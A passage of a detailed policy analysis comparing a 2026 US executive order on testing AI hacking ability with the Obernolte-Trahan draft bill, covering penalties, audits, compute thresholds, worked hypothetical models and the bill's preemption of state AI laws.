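The maximum fine of $1 million a day would be severe for a company just above the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would consume 73% of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day, of which the maximum fine would take about 0.5%. A violation that lasted the whole quarter would have cost Anthropic up to $92 million.

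Fines for different violations add up, but Anthropic would have to commit about 135 violations at once to lose the same share of its revenue as a company with $500 million in revenue would lose for one. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* suggests a daily maximum of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is greater. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, it would then face fines of up to $68 million a day, or about 37% of its revenue over a full year. The maximum for the smaller company would stay at $1 million a day.

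Lawyers disagree on whether the draft's penalties are tougher than those in the state laws. California allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Zweifel-Keegan treats these figures as caps on a company's total liability for an incident, which fines under the draft would greatly exceed. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft may be weaker, because it limits fines for a continuing violation to $1 million a day and the state laws do not clearly do so. For a long violation, Zweifel-Keegan is probably right. A company that went 100 days without publishing its framework could owe $100 million under the draft, and a state would have to interpret its own law broadly to claim as much.

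The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to obey the law. A company as rich as Anthropic would probably worry more about an injunction than about the fines, because defying one is contempt of court.

The draft is less clear about what would happen to a company that cooperated fully but had poor safeguards. CAISI could punish a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding documents, but Bullock found nothing that clearly requires a developer to act on the auditor's recommendations. CAISI might try to create that requirement by regulation, though courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read their powers so broadly. No agency could block a release, and the audits would cover models that companies had already trained, so a company with a bad audit could still release its next model.

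### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Many of the draft's critics think it requires too little of developers. The House Democratic Commission on AI said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The American Action Forum describes the rules as procedural. Companies have to document how they manage risks, but the draft does not specify how to build a safe model. Documentation may not be enough when the risks are hard to foresee. The legal test for auditors is also vague. There is no agreed way to weigh a model's possible medical discoveries against a small chance that it helps to start an epidemic. The developer knows most about both, and has a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

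Trahan responds that Congress has to see what is going on inside these companies before it can decide what else to regulate. She called the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer" and invited critics to suggest additions, ruling out only those that would be bad policy or invite free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. Bullock thinks the draft should not pass as written because of what it does to state laws, but he considers its safety rules the best that anyone has put before Congress. He also reports that Trahan's office has signaled it may fix the whistleblower gap and clarify the consequences of a bad audit.

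The sponsors' reply is reasonable for a first law, since the government now depends largely on information that companies volunteer. It is less convincing for the audits, because auditors are supposed to judge safety as well as provide information. The draft should specify what happens when their judgment is negative.

The draft itself could also face a First Amendment challenge, because it would compel companies to publish information about their models. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that the draft does not say what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. Courts usually presume that the rest survives, so a successful challenge could remove the safety duties but leave in place section 121, which suspends state laws on AI development.

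Companies would pay the private auditors who judge them, so an auditor known for being difficult might lose customers. Bullock expects Illinois's audits to deteriorate for this reason, as auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks the federal version could avoid this because CAISI could set minimum audit standards, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licenses. But those rules do not exist yet, so the auditors' independence would depend on how strictly CAISI wrote and enforced them.

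Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that the government examine developers itself. It argues that private auditors might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Trahan's office argues that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same kinds of technology as the companies they inspect. The Cato Institute says independent auditors would also make it harder for officials to block a disfavored company's models with unfounded safety claims, but warns that the industry could come to dominate the licensing system.

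The agility argument is a reason for the auditors to be private, but not for developers to choose and pay them. Even with private auditors, the government would need people to read the reports and bring cases. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce it, the draft would be "just words on paper". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI defended IVOs in the same article, and thought it would be riskier to do without them.

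Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, another technology trade group, supported the effort in general but said the "aggressive auditing regime" and the data-sharing rules could endanger trade secrets and private records. The concern has some basis, because unredacted documents would go to an outside firm, confidential reports could go to CAISI and several state governments, and thieves could steal any of these copies. But an auditor could not check much if it saw only what a company was willing to publish.

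Trahan also defends the draft as narrow, telling Hendrix that it intentionally excludes start-ups, mid-size firms, researchers and developers who release their models' weights. This overstates the exemption. Companies with no more than $500 million in revenue would be exempt from the audits, but a company with $60 million in revenue and one frontier model would still have to publish model reports and report incidents. Releasing the weights would not exempt a company that met the thresholds.

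### The rest of the draft

Title I also contains several smaller measures. It would increase penalties for using AI to impersonate federal officials, and order a study of whether the government pressures AI companies to restrict speech. Another section would double the maximum fine for mail and wire fraud to $2 million, but its separate clause for fraud committed with AI keeps the maximum at $1 million. Read literally, the section could give a fraudster a lower fine for using AI, which is almost certainly a drafting mistake.

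Title II, on education and work, would fund AI teaching and scholarships, set up a research hub in the Labor Department, and require employers to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. The department would also have to publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect. Title III would extend the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until 2035 and fund security work on widely used open-source software. Large frontier developers would also have to give the maintainers of that software access to their models, though the Cato Institute found it unclear whether the access would have to be free. Title IV would create a voluntary testing program, give researchers access to data and computing power, and have the United States form coalitions with friendly governments on technical standards. China could not join unless the US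 trade representative certified that it was complying with World Trade Organization rules.

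## Where do the order and the draft overlap, and where do they differ?

The order and the draft affect many of the same companies but use different criteria. The order covers a model if it is good enough at hacking, whatever it cost to train, while the draft covers a model if training took enough computing power and the developer earns enough money. The table compares the two texts as they stood in June 2026.

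| | The order | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | More than 10^26 computing operations in training, by a company with more than $50 million in annual revenue (more than $500 million for the heaviest duties) |
| Risks | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and other crimes by a model acting alone; loss of control |
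| Lead agency | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA director deciding which models qualify | CAISI, under the Commerce Department |
| Timing | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | A public report by the time of release, audits every six months, incident reports within 15 days |
| What the public sees | Nothing that the order requires | Safety frameworks and model reports, but not audit or incident reports |
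| Legal force | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | None unless Congress passes it; then binding on developers |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| How it could end | Any president can revoke it | Congress could repeal it, and the main rules expire after three years |

### Risks, agencies and timing

Cyberattacks are the only danger that appears in both texts, and the two cover them differently. In the draft, Obernolte and Trahan define three ways a frontier model can create catastrophic risk. The model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with assistance that isn't publicly available. It could escape the control of its developer or user. Or, with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", it could carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

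The draft's oversight condition excludes a lot of hacking. Suppose a gang uses a model to write attack code for a break-in that shuts down hospitals in several states, and gang members check and approve each step. Because people oversaw the model throughout, the attack probably falls outside the draft's definition, however much damage it does. The same model could easily qualify under the order, because the NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do.

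The order also treats hacking ability as useful. Its early-access plan aims to give strong models to the people who defend computer systems before attackers have anything similar. The draft's rules for frontier developers are about controlling danger, although a separate section on open-source software has a similar aim to the order's.

The draft puts CAISI in charge, while the order does not mention it. Under the draft, CAISI would have to consult the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies about its evaluation methods, so the NSA could still have some influence. The White House would also have to include CAISI's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The requirement to include the director might have given CAISI a place in the order's testing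 process, though officials could have argued that it didn't apply because the order gives the work to three agencies, not a White House group. Still, CAISI had lost influence to the security agencies that spring, and a legal right to attend the meetings would have helped it.

The timing rules in the two texts fit together fairly well. In the earlier example, a developer plans to give a model to banks and software companies on October 1, and to everyone on November 15. Under the order, the government could have the model from September 1. The draft requires a public report by the time a company "deploys" a frontier model, which means making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Lending a model to someone who is only assessing it does not count. Government testing in September would therefore not trigger the report, but giving the model to the banks on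 October 1 would, if they used it to look for flaws in their own systems. The public would then get the report about six weeks before it got the model.

If the draft had been law in April, Anthropic would have had to publish a report on Mythos Preview as soon as its partners received the model, assuming training took more than 10^26 operations.

The order gave agencies two months to design the testing framework, while the draft would give large developers a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The draft has no such delay for the duty to publish a report on each new model, which would apply from the day of enactment.

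### Secrecy and legal force

The order keeps the benchmark and the threshold classified. The draft would make public what companies write about their own models but keep most audit findings confidential. Audit reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. CAISI would publish periodic summaries of the findings across companies. It would also have to send Congress and the president an anonymized report on safety incidents every year, starting by January 2028.

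In June only the order had legal effect, and only on federal agencies, though some of that effect could still reach companies. The law firm Akin Gump expects CISA's directives to bring new technical requirements for contractors that sell to civilian agencies (*Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026). It also notes that the order does not override a developer's own terms of use, such as a ban on military applications, but thinks such bans may become harder to maintain when defense customers want access.

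National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026) correctly concludes that the two texts share aims but "deviate sharply on regulation style". It also says that together they confirm that the government intends to collaborate with the AI industry instead of imposing top-down mandates. That describes the order but not the draft bill, which would fine companies up to $1 million a day for not hiring an auditor.

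### How easily could each be undone?

Trump or a later president could revoke the order with a signature. Agencies could also neglect it, since nobody can sue to make them carry it out. The NSA could set the threshold so high that no model qualified, and because the threshold is classified, the public might never know.

Repealing a law is much harder than revoking an executive order, but most of the draft's important provisions would end on their own. The rules on safety frameworks and audits would expire after three years. CAISI currently has no formal authorization from Congress, FedScoop notes. The draft would provide it, but that section would also expire after three years unless Congress acted. The testing program in section 401 would last seven years.

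The order has no end date. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the draft's main rules would have lapsed less than a year into the next presidential term, while the order could still have been in force if no president had revoked it. The draft gives better protection against a president who changes course, but a later Congress would have to renew its main rules.

### Would the draft write the order into law?

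The draft would not write the order into law, although the two texts came out in the same week and both provide for voluntary testing. The Future of Privacy Forum says only that the draft's voluntary testing program "parallels" the order, which is a fair description. A bill to make the order permanent would need at least three of its provisions: the classified test of hacking ability, the NSA director's power to decide which models qualify, and the early-access period of up to 30 days. The draft has something similar to the first and nothing like the other two.

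The draft's provisions on frontier developers, cybersecurity and testing do not mention Trump's order, which was signed after the date on the draft's print stamp. A section on public data does cite Biden's revoked executive order, referring to Energy Department programs under it "or any successor program". That reference is probably left over from one of the earlier bills that, as DLA Piper notes, the draft builds on. In his order, Trump does not ask Congress for legislation.

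The draft comes closest to referring to the order in section 121, which would suspend some state laws. One purpose given in the section's opening finding is to "allow the Federal Government to establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks". That could equally describe the order's testing framework or the draft's own audits. Either way, a finding explains why Congress is acting and doesn't set up a program.

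Four other provisions come closer to the order in substance.

Section 102 would tell CAISI to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, which it already does. Apart from the audit reports, CAISI would work with public information and whatever companies chose to provide. It could not publish a company's information without consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the activity described in it. If a voluntary test showed that a model was dangerous, CAISI could warn the developer, but other agencies could not base a rule or a penalty on what the company had provided.

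The order asks for similar protections and leaves the details to agencies. The draft would also add an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which only Congress can create. However, the draft's ban on regulatory use covers information that companies give CAISI under a subsection that also includes the supervision of auditors, so a company might argue that the ban protects what it handed over for an audit. The sponsors can't have wanted that, since the audit section has its own penalties, but they should have ruled it out.

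Section 401 of the draft would give the energy secretary and the head of NIST a year to set up a program of testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out systems, using government laboratories and outside partners. They would have to give priority to finding security weaknesses, in classified testbeds at the national laboratories if necessary. The list of things to examine starts with "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", which is close to what the NSA's benchmark measures. It also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and the security of critical infrastructure, which go well beyond the order. Officials would also have to consider tests for models that are trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of genes, and could help someone create a pandemic.

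Any company that sells general-purpose models could volunteer them for testing under the program, as could companies that build AI agents or robots on such models. The program would have no threshold to pass and no set period before release. Only the company and the program's staff could see information that the company marked as confidential, although officials could publish combined results with identifying details removed. That confidentiality would reassure companies but could keep the NSA and CISA from using the results to protect networks, a large part of the order's purpose.

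Officials could have used existing programs for this work, so in principle they could have drawn on the order's benchmark, though the draft doesn't tell them to. Section 402 requires the Commerce Department to avoid duplicating the work of Energy Department research bodies and private companies, but leaves out the NSA.

**Access for open-source maintainers.** Section 311 of the draft uses the order's term "covered frontier model" but defines it differently, as a large frontier developer's frontier model that CISA's director judges to have cybersecurity or software engineering capabilities. Almost every general-purpose model can write some code, so the definition could be very easy to meet. Developers would have to give maintainers of open-source software that CISA had designated as critical access to these models. The maintainers would have to be based in the United States, work on widely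 used software, and show that they needed the help and could make good use of it. Developers could impose reasonable controls.

Section 311 of the draft resembles the order's plan to get strong models to trusted partners, except that it would be compulsory and would not promise anyone early access. It is oddly weak for a compulsory rule because it has no penalty for a developer that refuses. If both texts had been in force, "covered frontier model" would have had two federal definitions, one applied by the NSA and the other by CISA. Bill drafters often use "covered" in this way, so the shared phrase is poor evidence that either side copied the other.

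**The information-sharing law.** Section 301 would have helped the order most in practice. Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, and the draft would change that law's expiry year from 2026 to 2035. (The section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office gives the old year as 2025, which doesn't match the bill text.)

The same section would make clear that companies may use AI tools for the defensive work the law covers, and that they may share threat information with the civilian agencies responsible for particular industries, such as the Treasury for finance. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to begin an outreach plan for small and rural infrastructure operators, whom the order also tells CISA to help. These provisions would support work under the order, but the information-sharing law is more than a decade old and was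 due for renewal anyway.

A smaller overlap is in criminal law. The order directs prosecutors to prioritize wire fraud, among other crimes, when people use AI to break into computers, and the draft would change the fines for wire fraud. The order also names the main federal law against hacking, which the draft's section on fraud would not amend.

### What the sponsors said about the order

Obernolte and Trahan discussed the order in a June 4 op-ed, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that industry, safety experts and stakeholders agree it is "an important step", but that many are also asking "whether our laws can keep up". They then argued for their own bill, which they said must be durable enough to survive changes in Congress and the administration, although its rules would expire after three years.

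Akin Gump summarizes the sponsors' op-ed as arguing that the order is insufficient and that lasting rules will require Congress to act. That is a fair reading on the need for Congress, but the op-ed doesn't go as far as calling the order insufficient. The sponsors probably did think so, since they were proposing 269 pages of legislation. They may have worded it mildly because Obernolte is a Republican and would have needed Trump's signature on the bill.

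### Two invented models

Suppose two companies, each with $2 billion in annual revenue, finish training new models on the same day. The first model, Alder, took 8×10^25 operations to train and is excellent at hacking. The second, Birch, took 2×10^26 operations and is poor at hacking. Neither company has trained any other large model.

If Alder passes the NSA's threshold, it is a covered frontier model under the order. Its developer could offer the government early access and ask for help choosing trusted partners, or do neither. Under the draft, Alder is not a frontier model, because it used only 80% of the computing power the definition requires. Its developer would not have to publish a safety framework or a model report, hire an auditor, or tell CAISI if someone stole the weights. The whistleblower rules would still apply, since they cover AI companies in general.

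The order's process would not cover Birch, but the draft would. Birch used twice the computing power that the draft's definition requires, and its developer's revenue is over the $500 million line, so the developer would have all the duties of a large frontier developer. If its revenue were $40 million, it would have none of the duties for frontier developers.

The open-source provision, section 311, gives the strangest result because it applies only to models above the computing threshold. If CISA decided that Birch has some software engineering ability, its developer would have to share it with maintainers who want to find flaws in their code. Alder would be much more useful to them, but its developer wouldn't have to share it.

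The draft counts the computing used in the original training run together with any used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) or other substantial modification. If the developer used another 3×10^25 operations to improve Alder, the total would be 1.1×10^26 and Alder would become a frontier model.

Now suppose that one company made both models. Because of Birch, the company would count as a large frontier developer and would have to hire an auditor. But the draft's safety duties would still not cover Alder. The duties to publish a report and to report incidents apply to each frontier model. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor apply to the company, but the framework only has to cover the company's frontier models, and the legal definition of catastrophic risk is limited to harm from such models. An auditor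 who visited every six months would have no duty to examine Alder, even though it can break into banks.

### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

Many real models are in Alder's position. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI could do. McCandlish added that people often overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models. His post appeared at almost the same time as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that charts its models' progress.

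On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, which the draft also counts. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not frontier models by the draft's method.

In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison. Some later models probably are much bigger. A commenter replying to backslashN thought the disclosure was consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold and several Opus models being below it. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

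Anthropic would almost certainly still have been a large frontier developer under the draft. A company needs to have trained, or started training, only one frontier model, whether or not the model is on sale. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts show three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. One model above 10^26 operations would be enough to require an auditor and a safety framework. But most of the Claude models that people used in 2026 would have needed no public report, and a theft of their weights would not have been a reportable incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold, so their laws have the same problem.

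A computing threshold still has advantages. A developer can tell before training starts whether a model will pass it, while nobody without clearance can see where the NSA's line is. It also covers models with dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. For example, the order would miss Birch if it were poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses. But by December the threshold was a poor way to identify the most capable models, and CAISI's first recommendation on updating it would not have been due until January 2028.

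Kaplan's article was about another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on it. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The draft counts the computing power used in that stage, but this does not show whether the developer used it well. A direct test of a model's abilities, like the NSA's, avoids both problems, at least for the abilities it tests. A better law might apply to any model that either exceeds a computing threshold or shows dangerous capabilities in testing, which would cover both Alder and Birch.

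The draft would also be hard to enforce near the threshold. Model reports would not have to state how much computing power was used in training, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outside estimates are often wrong. An auditor with full access could check the figure, but only large frontier developers would have to hire one, so a company that kept all its models just under 10^26 operations would not have to.

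## What would happen to state AI laws?

The order leaves all state AI laws in force, but section 121 of the draft would override any state or local law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years from enactment. During that time, states could not pass such laws or enforce existing ones. This provision drew more opposition in June 2026 than any other part of the draft.

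### Development and deployment

Bullock quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including choosing training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. A state could not, for example, require developers to run a particular safety test before release.

States could still regulate what happens "upon or after" deployment, including how companies offer, distribute and use AI systems, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The draft would also leave in place laws that apply generally, such as those on civil rights, privacy and copyright. A state could still punish a bank for using a model that turns down borrowers because of their race. The draft would preserve the common law, the rules made by court decisions, under which an injured person can sue the maker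 of a defective product. Trahan told Hendrix that the current lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI would continue.

Section 121 applies to every AI model, although American Action Forum describes it as covering frontier models. The draft's federal safety duties are much narrower and would not cover a model like Alder, which is just below the computing threshold. States also could not write their own rules for how the developer trained or tested it. Trahan said that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is a moratorium, and that she would not sign on to one. The draft comes close to a moratorium on state regulation of how models below the thresholds are developed.

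### How Trahan's office sorts the laws

| State law | What it requires or covers | Treatment, according to Trahan's office |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports from frontier developers, plus outside audits in Illinois | "Federalized": similar rules would apply nationwide |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data, from developers of any size | Displaced |
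| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video, from companies with more than a million monthly users | Partly displaced, with voluntary federal standards instead |
| Laws on deploying or using AI | For example, AI in hiring, housing or health care | Kept |
| General laws and common-law claims | For example, civil rights, consumer privacy and product liability | Kept |

Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Section 121 would stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their frontier AI laws, and other sections would replace those laws with similar federal duties. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315, but this report conflicts with Trahan's own list.

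The federal rules would leave out some of the state laws' requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to keep state agencies informed about who owns them, while the draft has no such rule. California and Illinois also require frontier developers to tell employees about their whistleblower rights and give them a way to report problems anonymously inside the company. The draft would protect whistleblowers but would not require either measure.

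There could also be a gap between the end of state enforcement and the start of the federal rules. Companies would have a year to publish a federal safety framework, but the sponsors' summary of section 121 mentions no similar delay. If the draft had become law in December 2026, California might have immediately lost the power to enforce its framework rules, while the federal ones might not have applied until December 2027.

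Trahan's office defends displacing AB 2013 by arguing that start-ups and open-source developers should not have to comply with it. Transparency duties would instead fall on frontier developers. But the draft would not require those developers to describe training data in their mandatory model reports, so the public would lose AB 2013's training-data summaries from the largest companies too. The closest substitute is section 123, which would have NIST run a pilot program to design a template for documenting models.

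### A training-data rule that applies at release

The line between development and deployment is hard to apply to some laws. For example, a state might require every company to publish a summary of a model's training data on the day it releases the model. The duty starts at deployment, and the draft's definition of development does not list publishing a summary. A developer could comply without changing how it trains, apart from keeping records. On this reading, the state is regulating how companies offer models, which section 121 allows. But the summary is entirely about training, so a court could instead treat the law as a rule on development that takes effect at release.

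Trahan's office seems to take the second view, since its fact sheet lists AB 2013 as displaced, and Bullock agrees with that result. But a fact sheet from one member's office would not bind a court, and the text gives California a respectable argument against displacement. If the sponsors want to displace disclosure laws, the definition should mention disclosure.

A stricter law would be easier to classify. Suppose the state banned the release of any model trained on images of child abuse. The ban would apply at release, but a developer could comply only by changing how it trains its models. Bullock compares this kind of rule to California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs, which the Supreme Court considered in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouse operations, and the Court held that the sales ban did so in effect. Bullock expects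 courts to apply section 121 the same way, judging a state law by what it does in practice.

The word "specifically" makes section 121 narrower than federal statutes that displace every state law "relating to" a subject. But section 121 is broader than the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on junk email that displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject. Under the test Bullock expects, section 121 would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law, TRAIGA, including its ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. General criminal laws against such material would survive.

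### Chatbots, cars and software updates

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is one of many state laws meant to protect children from harmful chatbots. These laws impose duties on companies that operate chatbots, but Bullock thinks companies might have to retrain their models to meet some of them, and is unsure whether the laws would survive. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that laws on companion chatbots would remain unaffected. That is probably right for a rule that chatbots must tell users they are machines, since a company can add the notice without changing the model, but a rule that chatbots must never encourage self-harm is harder to meet without changing it.

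More than 100 unions, consumer groups and other organizations made this argument to congressional leaders in a June 18 letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They wrote that the way to stop a model from doing something dangerous is to train it not to, and that developers treat filters on its answers as a weak last defense. Companies could therefore present almost any rule on a model's behavior as a rule on its development.

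The letter's example is AB 1064, a California bill to keep companies from deploying chatbots that pose certain risks to children. Critics objected that the bill would force companies to change how they train and evaluate models. The letter presents this objection as the industry's strategy, but its footnote cites the Cato Institute, not an AI company. Still, a company's lawyers could easily make the same argument in court.

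The letter also lists laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that require self-driving cars to be able to obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. Those laws would probably survive, because they set conditions for operating a car, though a manufacturer could point out that its software learns to meet them in training. The phrase "almost any rule" therefore overstates the danger. The groups are more convincing on the cost of litigation. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case if it meant fighting a very rich company over section 121 for years.

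Another problem, raised by American Action Forum, is that developers keep changing models after release. The draft's definition of development ends at deployment. Section 121 might therefore not cover retraining a model that is already on sale, and states could regulate it, unless courts treated each update as a new model. The sponsors would need to clarify whether the section covers such updates.

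Bullock is more worried about laws that states have not yet passed. As models become more dangerous, legislatures might want to adopt rules in 2027, 2028 or 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026, and section 121 would block any that specifically regulated development. Bullock would accept a bill that displaced only the state rules the draft replaces, which cover frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. He predicts that most AI safety groups would then support the bill or stop opposing it.

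### The administration's campaign against state laws

Republican leaders had been trying for a year to get much broader preemption. One version of Trump's 2025 budget bill would have suspended most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In November, House leaders looked for a way to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defense bill, StateScoop reported. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban but said leaders were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

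In November, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11, he signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. A president cannot displace state laws without authority from Congress, so the order relied on other methods. Trump told the White House science office to recommend legislation preempting state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

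Trump also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws. The article describes the administration's campaign as stalled in the courts, but it cites threats of lawsuits and no rulings.

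The Justice Department also intervened against Colorado's law on algorithmic bias, an early target of the industry's complaints. Colorado replaced the law with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Scalise, Speaker Mike Johnson and three committee chairs promised the same day to act on it, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). The framework also proposed federal protection against unauthorized digital replicas of people and suggested ways for copyright holders to bargain with AI companies over payment. The draft includes neither, as Zweifel-Keegan notes.

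Section 121 would have only partly met the administration's aims. It would have overridden the best-known state laws on frontier models by statute, which Trump could not do by executive order. But it would have left states free to regulate how employers, landlords and hospitals use AI, and it would have expired after three years. It also came with audits and fines that the White House had not requested.

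It is uncertain how section 121 would have affected state laws such as Colorado's SB 189. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace SB 189 as well, while Trahan says that discrimination in hiring and housing would stay with the states. The draft also seems unlikely to resolve the legal doubts over the broadband money, although Broadband Breakfast suggests it could. The December order's threat to withhold that money was not limited to laws on AI development, so a state could have kept a strict law on AI in hiring under section 121 and still lost the money.

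By June the White House was negotiating a separate deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had forced the 99–1 vote. The package would combine preemption of some state laws with protections for children online, rules on deepfakes and age verification. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded that the Obernolte-Trahan draft was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress. A Blackburn spokesperson said the package would not be a blanket preemption of state AI laws.

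### The split in Congress

On the day the draft was released, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who lead the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, said they could not support it as written. Lieu had co-chaired the bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. The commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) adds that many of the groups they had consulted thought the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. The statement does not mention preemption. Lieu promised that the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year, Columbia Gorge News reported.

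Republicans were also divided over how much state law to preempt. Scalise had sought a ban on enforcing state AI laws generally in 2025, so section 121 offered much less than he wanted. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". *US House AI proposal draws tepid congressional response* (Whitford, 2026) reported that House leaders had not embraced the draft by June 9. The draft also needed support from Democrats, who were mostly asking for more regulation.

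### States, unions, safety groups and industry

On June 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter from state legislators urging Congress to reject section 121. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent signed it. The signers came from 42 states, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

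The legislators feared losing laws on AI models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, and laws against building AI that discriminates against workers or home buyers. They expected technology companies to use section 121 in court against laws it was not meant to cover. They also wrote that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. That is wrong for frontier developers but largely right for the subjects that worried the legislators most, because the draft has no federal rules on discrimination or on copyright in training.

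Civil rights groups made a similar complaint. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that faulty AI could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care, or lead to wrongful imprisonment. Many of those harms come from how organizations use AI, which states could still regulate. Section 121 would matter more for state laws requiring developers to test their models for bias before release.

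The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no", calling it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, also criticized preemption. Trahan replied that labor is "not a monolith" and that her office was talking with unions about their concerns. In her state, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible asked her on June 17 to reconsider.

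Safety groups liked the draft's purpose more than its preemption of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum.

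Many technology companies, including some represented by the two trade groups that backed the draft, want preemption because complying with different rules in each state costs money. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined the release, argued that a federal framework would prevent state-by-state fragmentation, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*.

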